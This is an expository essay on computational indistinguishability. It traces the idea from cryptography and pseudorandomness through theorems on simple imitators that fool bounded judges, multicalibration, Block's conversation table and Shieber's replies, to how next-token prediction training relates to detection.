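# Can a bounded predictor be indistinguishable from humans without modelling them?

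## What does it mean for a judge with limited resources to be unable to tell two sources apart?

Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable when no judge with limited computing power can tell, noticeably better than by guessing, which of them produced a sample. Cryptography researchers introduced the idea in 1982 to define precisely what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing, and computer scientists now use it to define randomness as well as secrecy. The idea also applies to language models, which learn to predict text that people wrote and can therefore produce text too. If no judge can tell such a system's text from a person's, whether the system must contain some model of people depends on who the judges are and on what "model" means.

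### Predictors, imitators and judges

A *source* is whatever process produced the real data: a person, a population, a game with rules. A *predictor* is a system that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what came before. A language model does this for every *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities along a text gives the predictor's probability for the text as a whole:

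$$q(x) = q(x_1)\, q(x_2 \mid x_1)\, q(x_3 \mid x_1 x_2) \cdots$$

Predicting one token at a time is therefore mathematically equivalent to assigning probabilities to whole documents, but the two tasks are not computationally equivalent. Cao and Vempala (2025) point out in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that computing the next token's probability from the probabilities of whole texts can require a sum over exponentially many texts.

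An *imitator* is a predictor used to generate text. It repeatedly draws a token at random according to its own probabilities and adds it to the text.

A *judge* is any procedure, human or automated, that examines a sample and guesses its source. Cryptographers call it a distinguisher. A judge may look for signs of machine prose, but Cao and Vempala also count tests of correctness or factuality as judges, because each checks whether a text has some property that the real texts have.

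Suppose a judge says "machine" on 60% of machine samples and 50% of human ones. The judge's *advantage* is the difference, 0.1. If a fair coin decides which kind of sample the judge sees, this judge is right 55% of the time. The 60% means little on its own, because a judge who always says "machine" labels every machine sample correctly but has an advantage of zero. A negative advantage is as informative as a positive one of the same size, because reversing the judge's verdicts changes the sign.

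### Log loss and the best possible judge

We can work out all the relevant quantities by hand for a source of one-word answers. Suppose a person answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A judge who sees a single answer does best by saying "machine" when the answer is "yes". This judge says "machine" on 60% of machine samples and 50% of human ones, just like the judge in the last paragraph.

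*Log loss* is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually came next. Here it is ½(−ln 0.6) + ½(−ln 0.4), or about 0.7136, in the units that go with natural logarithms (nats). A predictor with the right probabilities would still have a log loss of ln 2, about 0.6931, because the person's answers really are unpredictable. This floor is the *entropy* of the source. The predictor's excess over the floor, about 0.0204, is the *KL divergence* of the predictor from the source:

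$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where p is the source and q the predictor. Cao and Vempala prove the same accounting for whole documents: the total log loss over a text equals the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence. Any training step that lowers the expected loss therefore lowers the divergence by exactly as much. What the loss does not reveal is how much divergence remains, since nobody knows the entropy of human writing exactly.

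*Statistical distance*, also called total variation distance, is the largest advantage that any judge could have, with no limit on computation. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\delta(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

For the yes-or-no answers that is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the simple judge was already the best one. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality, which *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) gives in its mathematical appendix, connects the two measures:

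$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 2\,\delta(p,q)^2$$

Rearranged, the inequality says that no judge's advantage can exceed the square root of half the KL divergence. In the example, this bound is 0.101 and the true advantage is 0.1, so the bound is nearly tight.

A predictor with very little excess loss is hard to detect, but *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L_1 balls* (2012) notes that the converse is not guaranteed. Suppose the person says "maybe" once in a thousand answers, and the predictor gives "maybe" a probability of zero but gets the relative frequencies of the other answers right. A judge then has an advantage of at most 0.001 on a single answer, yet the KL divergence is infinite. So a predictor that is hard to detect may still be badly wrong about rare events.

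The guarantee also weakens with length. For a judge who reads a window of k tokens in a document of n tokens, Cao and Vempala derive from Pinsker's inequality that the advantage, averaged over positions in the document, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

If the window is 100 tokens long, keeping every judge's advantage below 0.1 by this route requires an average excess loss under 0.0002 nats per token, a hundredth of the error in the yes-or-no example. This is a strict requirement for long passages, partly because it covers judges with unlimited computing power, which do not exist.

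### Judges who run out of time

The best possible judge says "machine" for exactly those samples that the imitator is more likely than the source to produce. Identifying those samples is trivial when the answers are one word long, but for long texts it may take more computation than anyone could finish.

In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) built a theory on that gap. They studied public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the receiver, who holds a private key, can decrypt it efficiently. Earlier schemes aimed to make the whole message hard to recover. Goldwasser and Micali thought this was too weak and compared it to covering one's face with a handkerchief: close friends still recognise the wearer, and strangers can still see height and hair colour. Similarly, a scheme might hide most messages but not English sentences,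 or hide a message while leaking part of it. One application they had in mind was playing cards over the telephone, where even the colour of a card must stay hidden.

Goldwasser and Micali define security by comparison with guessing. If an easily computed yes-or-no property holds for 70% of messages, an adversary who knows this can be right 70% of the time without looking at the encrypted text. The scheme is secure if, for any easily computed property, looking at the encrypted text raises the adversary's success rate by no more than a tiny ε, which they called the adversary's advantage. Public-key schemes that always encrypt the same message in the same way fail this test, because "the encrypted version of this message is an even number" is a property of the message that anyone can read off the encrypted text. Goldwasser and Micali fixed this by tossing coins while encrypting, so that each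 message has many possible encodings. They proved the resulting scheme secure assuming that an old problem about square roots in modular arithmetic is hard.

In *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book* (2019), the computer scientist Oded Goldreich credits Goldwasser and Micali with proposing, in this work, that computationally indistinguishable objects be treated as equivalent, an idea that applies well beyond encryption.

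Under the modern definition, as Goldreich (2000) gives it in *Pseudorandomness*, two families of sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient judge has only a negligible advantage in telling them apart. Theorists call a program *efficient* if it runs in *polynomial time*, even if it tosses coins as it runs. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the length then multiplies the time by four or by eight, whereas if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, each additional bit of input doubles the time. An advantage is *negligible* if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and the reciprocal of every other polynomial. If an event has negligible probability, the chance of seeing it remains negligible even when the experiment is repeated a polynomial number of times.

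A definition about ever longer inputs does not apply directly to one particular language model and one particular population of writers. Goldreich remarks that the theory could instead fix the input lengths and the judge's resources in advance, though its statements would be clumsier. Cao and Vempala take this approach, calling two sources ε-indistinguishable to judges of a given size if no such judge has an advantage above ε. This version is more useful for real systems because it requires stating the size and ε.

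### Randomness from a short key

The standard example of the gap between the two kinds of indistinguishability is the *pseudorandom generator*, an efficient program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient judge can tell from random. With a 128-bit key and a million-bit output, the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A judge with unlimited time could run the generator on every key and say "machine" whenever the sample was among the outputs. That judge's advantage would be almost exactly 1. But a computer that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. So the statistical distance between the two sources is close to the maximum, but if the generator is good, no judge who has to finish in a reasonable time can tell them apart.

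Goldreich contrasts the computational account of randomness, which makes randomness relative to the observer, with two older theories. In Claude Shannon's information theory, a short key holds too little information to yield a longer perfectly random string. Kolmogorov's theory measures the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The million-bit string is not random under either theory.

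Pseudorandom generators depend on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but which no efficient program can run backwards, except with negligible probability, when the input is random. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard. Goldreich reports the theorem that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. One direction follows because a good generator must itself be hard to run backwards. Anyone who could efficiently recover keys from its output could tell that output from random bits by trying to recover a key and checking the result.

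The other half is easiest to follow when the one-way function f turns each string of n bits into a different string of n bits. After a slight modification, any one-way function has a *hard-core bit*, a single bit b(s) that can be computed from the input s but that no efficient program can guess from f(s) appreciably better than by tossing a coin. We pick s at random and write down f(s) followed by b(s), which turns n bits into n + 1. The first n bits are perfectly random, because f only rearranges the strings, and the last bit looks random to any efficient judge who has seen the others. To get more bits, we output one, use the remaining n as the new key, and repeat.

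Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow still counted the problem as open on December 3, 2026, after AI systems had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but expects no proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is more hopeful. In *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, Basu and Sabin (2026) quote him as feeling that such a proof "is not far". A proof that P and NP differ might still not show that one-way functions exist, because a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs, while P versus NP concerns the hardest inputs.

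Particular candidates can also fail. In December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The theory needs only one one-way function to exist. Still, nearly every claim that "no efficient judge" can do something rests on an assumption of this kind, which most specialists believe but none has proved.

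### Why passing every test means resisting every prediction

Yao's *Theory and Applications of Trapdoor Functions* (1982) proposed a new information theory, concerned with information that "can be accessed through a feasible computation". One of its results links judges to predictors. Manuel Blum and Micali had defined a good generator as one whose next bit nobody can efficiently predict. Yao showed that efficiently generated strings pass every efficient test, meaning that no efficient judge can tell them from coin tosses, if and only if no efficient predictor, given the beginning of a string, can guess the next bit appreciably better than chance.

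One direction is easy, and the lecture notes *pseudorandom generators* prove it in a sentence or two. A predictor that beats chance can serve as a judge by predicting the next bit and answering "machine" if the prediction is correct.

The other direction requires building a predictor out of a judge, although the judge looks at whole strings and may not make predictions about individual bits. The construction uses the *hybrid argument*, which Goldreich also traces to Goldwasser and Micali. *Computational Indistinguishability* (2015), a set of lecture notes, presents it for strings of N bits. It uses a chain of mixed sources in which hybrid k takes its first k bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. Hybrid 0 is all coin tosses and hybrid N is the generator's real output, so if the judge has an advantage of ε, its rate of answering "machine" rises by ε from hybrid 0 to hybrid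 N. The chain has N steps, so at least one of them must raise the rate by ε/N or more.

The two hybrids on either side of that step differ only in bit k + 1, which is real in one and a coin toss in the other. The judge reacts to this difference, so a predictor can use the judge to guess bit k + 1 of a real string from the first k bits. The predictor keeps those k bits, fills in the rest of the string with coin tosses, and shows the result to the judge. If the judge says "machine", the predictor guesses the value it tossed for bit k + 1. Otherwise it guesses the opposite value. A little algebra shows that the guess is correct with probability at least ½ + ε/N.

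Dividing by N doesn't matter in the theory, because N is a polynomial and a non-negligible number divided by a polynomial is still non-negligible. In practice, it can make the predictor much weaker than the judge it is built from. If a judge has an advantage of 0.1 on strings of 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees only a predictor that is right 50.01% of the time, and it would take on the order of a hundred million guesses to tell that predictor from a coin flip.

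Yao's theorem also compares strings with coin tosses, which human writing does not resemble. For language, it is more natural to ask whether a judge can improve on a predictor's probabilities. Cao and Vempala prove, as a counterpart to Yao's theorem, that any judge that tells a language model's text from human text better than chance can be used to lower the model's log loss.

### What can limit a judge

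A judge can lack information as well as computing time. Goldreich illustrates both with a coin toss. Alice tosses the coin, and Bob must call the outcome while it is still in the air. The coin's motion already determines the result, but Bob cannot measure it, so he does no better than chance. If he had instruments that recorded everything, he would still do no better, because he could not work through the data before the coin landed. If the instruments were connected to a fast enough computer, he might do better than chance. The coin behaves the same way in all three cases, but the toss is random for Bob whenever he lacks either the information or the computing power to predict it.

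A judge who sees only part of a sample lacks information in Bob's sense. For example, a source might toss two fair coins and then report a third result, "heads" if the two agree and "tails" if they differ. Any two of the three results look like independent fair tosses, so a judge who can inspect only two has no advantage, however powerful the judge's computer. A judge who reads all three has an advantage of 0.5, because the source always obeys the rule and three independent fair tosses obey it half the time. Goldreich lists "local tests" of this sort among the limited judges that theorists have studied, alongside machines with little memory and very shallow circuits. The window of k tokens in Cao and Vempala's work is the same kind of limit.

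The number of samples also matters. With a single yes-or-no answer, the best advantage against the predictor above was 0.1. Suppose the judge instead collects 100 independent answers and says "machine" if at least 56 are yes. It will say "machine" for about 82% of machine batches and 14% of human ones, so simply counting answers raises its advantage to nearly 0.7.

Whether a judge can tell two sources apart also depends on whether the judge can ask questions. A judge who only listens cannot tell a recording of a person answering ten fixed questions from the person answering them live, but a judge who asks an eleventh question can. Results about judges who read finished transcripts therefore do not apply to judges who hold a conversation, as in a Turing test.

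Finally, what a judge can detect depends on access to the imitator's internals. Cryptographers normally assume that the adversary knows the algorithm but not the key. A pseudorandom generator's output passes as random only while the key is secret, because anyone who has the key can run the generator again and compare the outputs. A judge who has a language model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, is in a somewhat similar position. They can compute the probability the model assigns to a given text, which someone with only the text cannot do.

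### Three senses of "modelling"

So an imitator may satisfy a whole class of judges. What it would have to contain to do so depends on what it means to "model" a source, and people use the word in at least three ways.

A hallway lamp has a single button. The lamp is off at first, each press switches it, and a log records every press along with occasional reports that the lamp is on or off. A predictor must predict these reports. Suppose one predictor uses a small table that covers logs of up to ten presses and gives even odds for anything longer. If longer logs are rare, its probabilities nearly always equal the source's, and its log loss is close to the minimum. This is a *statistical match*. But after an eleventh press, its prediction no longer depends on whether the lamp is on or off.

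A second predictor rereads the log before each report, crosses out the presses in pairs, and predicts "on" if one press is left over. This works for a log of any length. The predictor treats two histories alike exactly when they leave the lamp in the same condition, which is called *state recovery*. A predictor that matched its source's statistics exactly over every possible history would also have state recovery, because histories that lead to the same situation have the same future. Real predictors can match their sources without state recovery because they match only approximately, and on average over the histories that tend to occur.

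The lamp has a switch with two positions. It keeps no log and crosses nothing out. A third predictor that stored one bit and flipped it at each press would be a *mechanism match* for the lamp, because the steps it used to compute its answers would correspond to the lamp's.

A judge who sees ordinary logs will rarely detect the first predictor, but one who can press the button eleven times will detect it easily. The second predictor always gives the same answers as the third, so no judge, however powerful, can tell them apart without looking inside them.

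When the source is a person instead of the lamp, a statistical match means giving the same probabilities to the person's words. State recovery means treating two conversations alike when they leave the person knowing and wanting the same things. A mechanism match means producing the words by something like the person's own thinking. Whether a bounded predictor can be indistinguishable from humans without modelling them depends on which of these "modelling" means. If it means a mechanism match, the definition of indistinguishability allows it, because the definition concerns outputs and different mechanisms can have the same outputs. If it means state recovery, the answer depends on how often the judges reach histories where the predictor confuses one situation with another. If it means a statistical match, the answer depends on the judge's computing power. An unlimited judge finds any mismatch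 in the probabilities, but a limited judge can fail to tell a fair coin from a pseudorandom generator even though their probabilities differ enormously.

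## How complex must an imitator be to fool a given class of judges?

Pseudorandom generators imitate about the simplest source there is, a run of coin tosses, but an imitator of something as complicated as a person need not be complicated in proportion. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved this in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (2009). For any source of yes-or-no answers, any class of judges and any tolerance ε, there is an imitator, built from roughly 1/ε² of those judges, that no judge in the class can detect with an advantage above ε. Its complexity depends on the judges and on ε, however complex the source is.

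### Building an imitator out of judges

Let g(x) be the chance that a person answers yes to question x, and let h(x) be the chance that the imitator does. Questions come at random from some fixed distribution. The judge sees one question and one answer, and has to say whether the answer came from the person or the imitator.

For each judge, define f(x) as the probability that the judge says "human" when the answer to x is yes, minus the probability that the judge says "human" when the answer is no. So f(x) is 1 if the judge takes a yes to x as proof of a human, −1 if the judge takes a no as proof, and 0 if the answer makes no difference. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, note that the judge's advantage is then

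$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,(g(x)-h(x))\big]$$

where E means the average over questions. A judge does well by favouring yes on the questions where the imitator says yes too seldom, and no on the questions where it says yes too often.

This also gives us a way to repair the imitator. We start with h(x) = 1/2 for every question, so the imitator tosses a fair coin. If some judge f has an advantage above ε, we add εf(x) to h(x), then set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. (If the advantage is negative, we use the judge who gives the opposite verdicts.) We then look for a judge who can detect the new imitator, and repeat until there is none.

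To see that the process has to stop, we can follow the mean squared error, E[(g − h)²]. It is at most 1/4 at the start, because g lies between 0 and 1 and h is 1/2. A correction turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}[(g-h-\varepsilon f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2] - 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[f(g-h)] + \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]$$

The middle term lowers the error by more than 2ε², because the judge's advantage was above ε, and the last term raises it by at most ε². Cutting h off at 0 and 1 can only bring it closer to g, so each correction lowers the error by more than ε². Since the error can't fall below zero, there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 for ε = 0.1 and 2,500 for ε = 0.01.

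In a small example, half of the questions are about food. The person says yes to a food question unless the dish contains coriander, as a tenth of the dishes do, and says yes to 30% of the other questions according to some private rule. The judges can tell only whether a question is about food. If the imitator answers by tossing a coin, the best judge says "human" when the answer is yes to a food question or no to any other, and has an advantage of 0.3. With ε = 0.1, one correction changes the imitator's probabilities of saying yes to 0.6 for food questions and 0.4 for the others, and a second changes them to 0.7 and 0.3. The best judge's advantage is then 0.1, which equals ε, so the process stops.

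The mean squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.20 to 0.17. Most of the error remains because the imitator has no information about coriander or the private rule. None of these judges could have used that information.

The published proofs handle corrections differently from this one. Trevisan and colleagues keep a running total of the corrections and cut off only the total, so their imitator is a weighted sum of judges with a floor and a ceiling. Dwork and Tankala round h after every step, which raises the limit to 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 for ε = 0.1. They also report other researchers' result that an imitator that only consults the judges, without using anything about how they work, needs at least on the order of 1/ε² consultations.

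Trevisan and colleagues show that an earlier result in graph theory, by Frieze and Kannan, is a special case of their theorem. Suppose the imitator has to approximate a network of friendships, and each judge picks two groups of people and counts the friendships between them. A weighted sum of a limited number of such pairs of groups approximates the whole network. The number of pairs needed depends on the accuracy required, not on the size of the network.

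A small imitator may still be hard to find. Each round requires finding a judge who can detect the current imitator, and the naive way is to try every judge in the class, which is hopeless if the class contains every program up to some reasonable size. (For language models, Cao and Vempala's result puts the minimisation of log loss in place of this search.)

### What the imitator has to get right

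In an extreme case, a person answers every question by a fixed rule with a secret key, so that half of the answers are yes and no efficient judge can guess which. The coin-tossing imitator then fools every efficient judge without any corrections, although its squared error is 1/4, the largest possible starting value. Dwork, Kim and colleagues discuss an example of this kind in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2021), and regard a prediction of 1/2 for everyone as the best computationally feasible understanding of such a source. A judge who could ask the same question twice would soon catch the imitator contradicting itself, but the judges in the theorem see only one answer each.

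The imitator must get right whatever the judges can predict. Suppose one judge in the class correctly predicts the person's answer 95% of the time, and says "human" when the answer matches the prediction. This judge says "human" for 95% of the person's answers. If the imitator keeps the judge's advantage to 0.1, the judge must also say "human" for at least 85% of the imitator's answers. The imitator therefore differs from the prediction on at most 15% of questions, and the prediction is wrong on 5%, so the imitator's answer differs from the person's on at most 20%. Trevisan and colleagues prove more generally that, for sources that always answer the same question in the same way, the imitator's error rate is at most twice that of the best predictor in the class, plus ε.

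If some judge can compute the person's rule exactly, then by the same reasoning the imitator must agree with the person on at least 90% of questions. So a class of judges can force a statistical match, but only where the judges can themselves predict the person.

The construction works for judges of any kind, including people, but an imitator built from human judges contains those judges. If experienced judges spot machines by imagining what a person would have said, the imitator includes that imagining too. It needs no model of the particular person it imitates, but with ε = 0.1 it may contain 25 models of people in general. Other imitators might need less modelling. Still, this seems to me the most important qualification to the idea that the theorem lets an imitator do without a model of humans, because the judges who matter most in practice are human.

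### Why a slightly stronger judge may expose it

Every lock has a key, but no key opens every lock. The theorem has the same form. For each class of judges there is a simple imitator that fools the whole class, but the imitator may change with the class, and nothing guarantees a simple one that fools every class at once. (A perfect copy of the source would do it, but a copy is as complex as the source.)

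Trevisan and colleagues prove that an imitator can't in general be much smaller than the judges it has to fool. For any size s, they pick a source whose answers come from a random polynomial with roughly s coefficients. With high probability over that choice, no imitator of size s correlates more than slightly with the answers. But a judge only moderately larger than s can store the polynomial, compute the right answer and accept only that answer as human. This judge accepts every answer from the source and at most 55% of the imitator's, for an advantage of at least 0.45.

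A cruder imitator makes the same point about whole texts. Trevisan and colleagues credit Elad Verbin with the observation that a random sample of real texts, if it is large enough, fools every judge up to a given size. The imitator picks a text from its list and prints it. Suppose the judges are all the programs of up to a million bits, and each reads one text. By a standard bound on sampling error (Hoeffding's inequality), a list of m texts misrepresents a given judge's rate of saying "human" by more than ε with probability at most

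$$2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

There are about 2 to the power of a million such programs. For ε = 0.1, a list of about 35 million texts is long enough that the probabilities of failing to fool each program add up to less than 1, so some list of that length fools them all.

This imitator only outputs texts from its list. A judge large enough to store the list can label any text on it as machine-written and will almost always be right, since people hardly ever produce the same long text twice. A judge that sees about 7,000 of the imitator's texts has an even chance of seeing a repeat.

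Dwork and Tankala avoid part of the limit by fixing the source before choosing the imitator's size, whereas in the counterexample above the source depends on that size. For any fixed source, there is a size s, within a range set in advance, at which an imitator no larger than s fools judges as large as s¹⁰⁰ with a tolerance of 0.1. Their proof uses the same corrections, but after each one it admits judges far larger than the current imitator. The error can fall at most 33 times, so eventually even these judges find nothing to correct.

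However, for questions of n bits, the upper end of the range is n raised to a power of about 10³⁰⁰. Judges more complex than s¹⁰⁰ may still detect the imitator.

### Judges who can examine the predictor

So far the judges have seen only questions and answers. Dwork, Kim and colleagues ask what happens when the judges can also examine the predictor. Their main example is a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving for five years. Nobody can rerun a patient's five years to measure a probability, so it isn't obvious what would make an estimate of 70% correct. They propose *outcome indistinguishability*, which requires that a class of judges be unable to distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes simulated using the program's estimates.

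The judge is a medical board that always sees a patient's file and an outcome, which may be real or simulated. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of further access and prove that, at each level, a predictor of the size shown is enough to fool the board. The size of the judges is s, the number of bits in a patient's file is d, and O(1/ε²) means at most some constant times 1/ε².

| Access | What else the board sees | Sufficient size of the predictor |
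|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | The program's estimate for this patient | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle | Its estimates for up to q patients of the board's choice | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The program itself | d^(2^O(1/ε²)), for judges of polynomial size |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the real causes of survival are.

With no access, the requirement amounts to *multiaccuracy*, which means that the average estimate must be close to the actual survival rate in every group of patients that the judges can pick out. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, equate this with the condition in the 2009 theorem. With sample access, the requirement becomes *multicalibration*. A program is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of survival, about 70% survive. It is multicalibrated if this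 also holds within every group that the judges can pick out.

The difference shows up when errors cancel. Suppose 70% of a group survive, but the program arbitrarily gives half the group a 90% chance of survival and the other half 50%. The average estimate is right, so a board that sees only files and outcomes, and can't tell the halves apart, has no advantage. A board that sees the estimates can say "real" when a patient given 50% survives or one given 90% dies. It will say "real" for 50% of the real outcomes and 30% of the simulated ones, an advantage of 0.2. Stricter definitions of multicalibration can require a more complex imitator than the table suggests. For one such definition, Dwork and Tankala give a construction that uses about 1/ε⁴ judges, compared with 1/ε² for multiaccuracy.

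Oracle access requires a much larger predictor, because the judges' verdicts now depend on the predictor. Each correction adds a judge that makes q queries to the old predictor, so the new program has to contain about q copies of the old one. With ten queries per judge and 25 corrections, the program grows by a factor of around 10²⁵.

Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that some such growth is unavoidable. Their evidence involves a program that must count the sets of k people in a network who all know each other, a problem that seems to get rapidly harder as k grows. A judge can check the program's count for sets of four without counting them directly. The judge asks the program how many sets of three there are among each person's friends, adds up the answers and divides by four, because every set of four is counted once for each of its members. Another judge checks the sets of three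 in the same way, and so on down to a case simple enough to compute directly.

This chain of judges forces the predictor to solve the hardest problem in the series, once extra steps are added to turn counts into yes-or-no outcomes and tolerate occasional errors. In a network of d people, each judge runs in only about d³ time. If counting is as hard as researchers believe, the predictor's running time must grow as d to a power proportional to k.

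Judges with no access to the predictor can force it to match only what they could have predicted themselves. If they can query it, fairly weak judges can force it to do nearly as much computation as working out the source's outcomes would take. Dwork and colleagues therefore argue that auditors should at least be able to query the programs they audit. The theorem guarantees that some predictor passes at every level of access, though that predictor need not be close to the truth. Dwork and colleagues describe the result as "an incorrect model that cannot be detected by efficient inspection".

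### Block's table of every conversation

Philosophers have raised a similar problem by asking whether a machine could hold a good conversation without thinking. The usual setting is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

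Block imagines a team of programmers who list every typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'.

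Block uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences per hour, that makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe, so an obvious objection is that nobody could build his machine. Block replies that this doesn't matter because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be logically possible.

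One could repair the definition by requiring that the machine avoid this kind of exponential growth. Block objects that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on how the machine produces its replies and not only on what they are. He also offers a counterexample that needs no table: a computer that stores the positions and velocities of all the particles in your body and calculates how your fingers would move over the keys. To continue the conversation for another hour, it only has to solve the same equations for longer. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, though he admits the point needs more argument.

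Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the table is logically possible and asks what follows if we also assume a little physics. His argument has two parts. The first goes from a sample of conversations to a general ability. Suppose a machine could reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks k conversations at random, the chance that the machine does well in three quarters of them is at most

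$$e^{-k/16}$$

That is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand.

A table that covers any fixed fraction of the possible conversations doubles in size with every extra bit of conversation. Shieber estimates that the observable universe could hold at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, if every region of the smallest physically meaningful size held one, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could cover about 670 bits of conversation. At one bit per character, a common estimate for English, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that capacity, the table could cover only about 800 words.

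Shieber (2014) adds in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* that the machine has to fetch its replies, and no signal travels faster than light. A table the size of the universe would last 36.6 seconds in a Turing Test if signals took no time to travel. When travel time is included, the limit is about 27 seconds, however large the universe is. With a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile would last 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes in a short summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

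Shieber's calculation is convincing against a complete table but weaker against partial ones, because it assumes that the judge samples evenly from all possible conversations. Real judges tend to ask similar things, so a table of common exchanges covers much more of what they ask. Block himself suggests combining a fairly small table with conversational tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's remarks into questions. Shieber can reply that judges are free to ask unusual questions, and that a judge who chooses each question based on earlier answers may do better than one who samples at random.

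### Small imitators that do not resemble their source

Shieber's argument rules out imitators that are too big, but the 2009 theorem shows that small ones exist. An imitator made from 25 judges takes up about 25 times as much space as one judge, plus a little for adding up the verdicts, so if the judges fit easily in the universe, the imitator does too. It may also have almost nothing in common with the source, as with the coin-tosser that stands in for a person with a secret key. Passing a long test is therefore good evidence that a machine is not a table of every conversation, but the machine may still work differently from a person and even give different answers.

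Shieber doesn't claim otherwise. He says that he has answered Block's argument, but leaves open whether some other argument shows that the test is insufficient. He wants the test to provide evidence of a general capacity to reply sensibly, and the theorem's imitators are no counterexample to that as long as some of the judges can recognise a sensible reply. If such a judge accepts 99% of a person's answers, the same judge will accept at least 89% of the answers from an imitator with a tolerance of 0.1. The imitator can still lack any capacity that the judges can't check for.

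The theorem also assumes that the judge takes questions as they come, whereas in a real conversation the judge chooses them. Suppose one question in a thousand is of some strange kind, and the imitator gets all of those wrong. These errors add at most 0.001 to the advantage of the theorem's judge, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the process may never correct them. But in a conversation, a judge who suspects the weakness can ask only questions of that kind.

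## Does training on next-token prediction produce such an imitator?

Developers train language models by adjusting a network's weights to lower its log loss on text that people wrote, rather than by finding judges who can detect the model and correcting it. In theory the result is much the same, because any judge who can detect a model can be used to lower its loss. If no change can lower the loss, no such judge exists. In December 2025 Cao and Vempala proved a version of this for one type of network. Real language models only partly meet the theorem's conditions, and the models that people chat with meet fewer of them.

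### How catching a model helps to improve it

Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, used the idea to explain why generative adversarial networks (GANs) never caught up with plain next-token prediction for text. GANs, which train a generator against a judge, had produced strikingly realistic images. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argued that training a text generator against a judge is a roundabout way of lowering its log loss.

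Suppose a judge says "machine" on text x with probability f(x), and has an advantage of a against the model q. We can build a new model that produces suspicious texts less often:

$$q'(x) = \frac{q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}}{Z}$$

Here Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Write E_p for an average over real texts and E_q for an average over the model's. Then Z is E_q of the factor e^(−af), which is at most 1 − aE_q[f] + a²/2. The log loss therefore falls by

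$$L(q)-L(q') = -a\,\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \log Z \;\ge\; a\big(\mathbb{E}_q[f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]\big) - \frac{a^2}{2} = \frac{a^2}{2}$$

because the difference in brackets is the judge's advantage.

The best judge of the yes-or-no predictor in the first section had an advantage of 0.1. The correction lowers that predictor's probability of "yes" from 0.6 to about 0.576. This reduces the log loss from 0.7136 to 0.7048, a drop of 0.0088, which is more than the guaranteed 0.005.

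Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also prove a converse. If a second model predicts human text better than the first, we can make a judge that distinguishes the first model's text from human text by comparing the probabilities the two models give to a passage. Suppose the second model's loss on 100-token passages is lower by 1 nat in total, and the two models' probabilities for a passage never differ by more than a factor of e²⁰. The judge's advantage against the first model is then at least 1/40.

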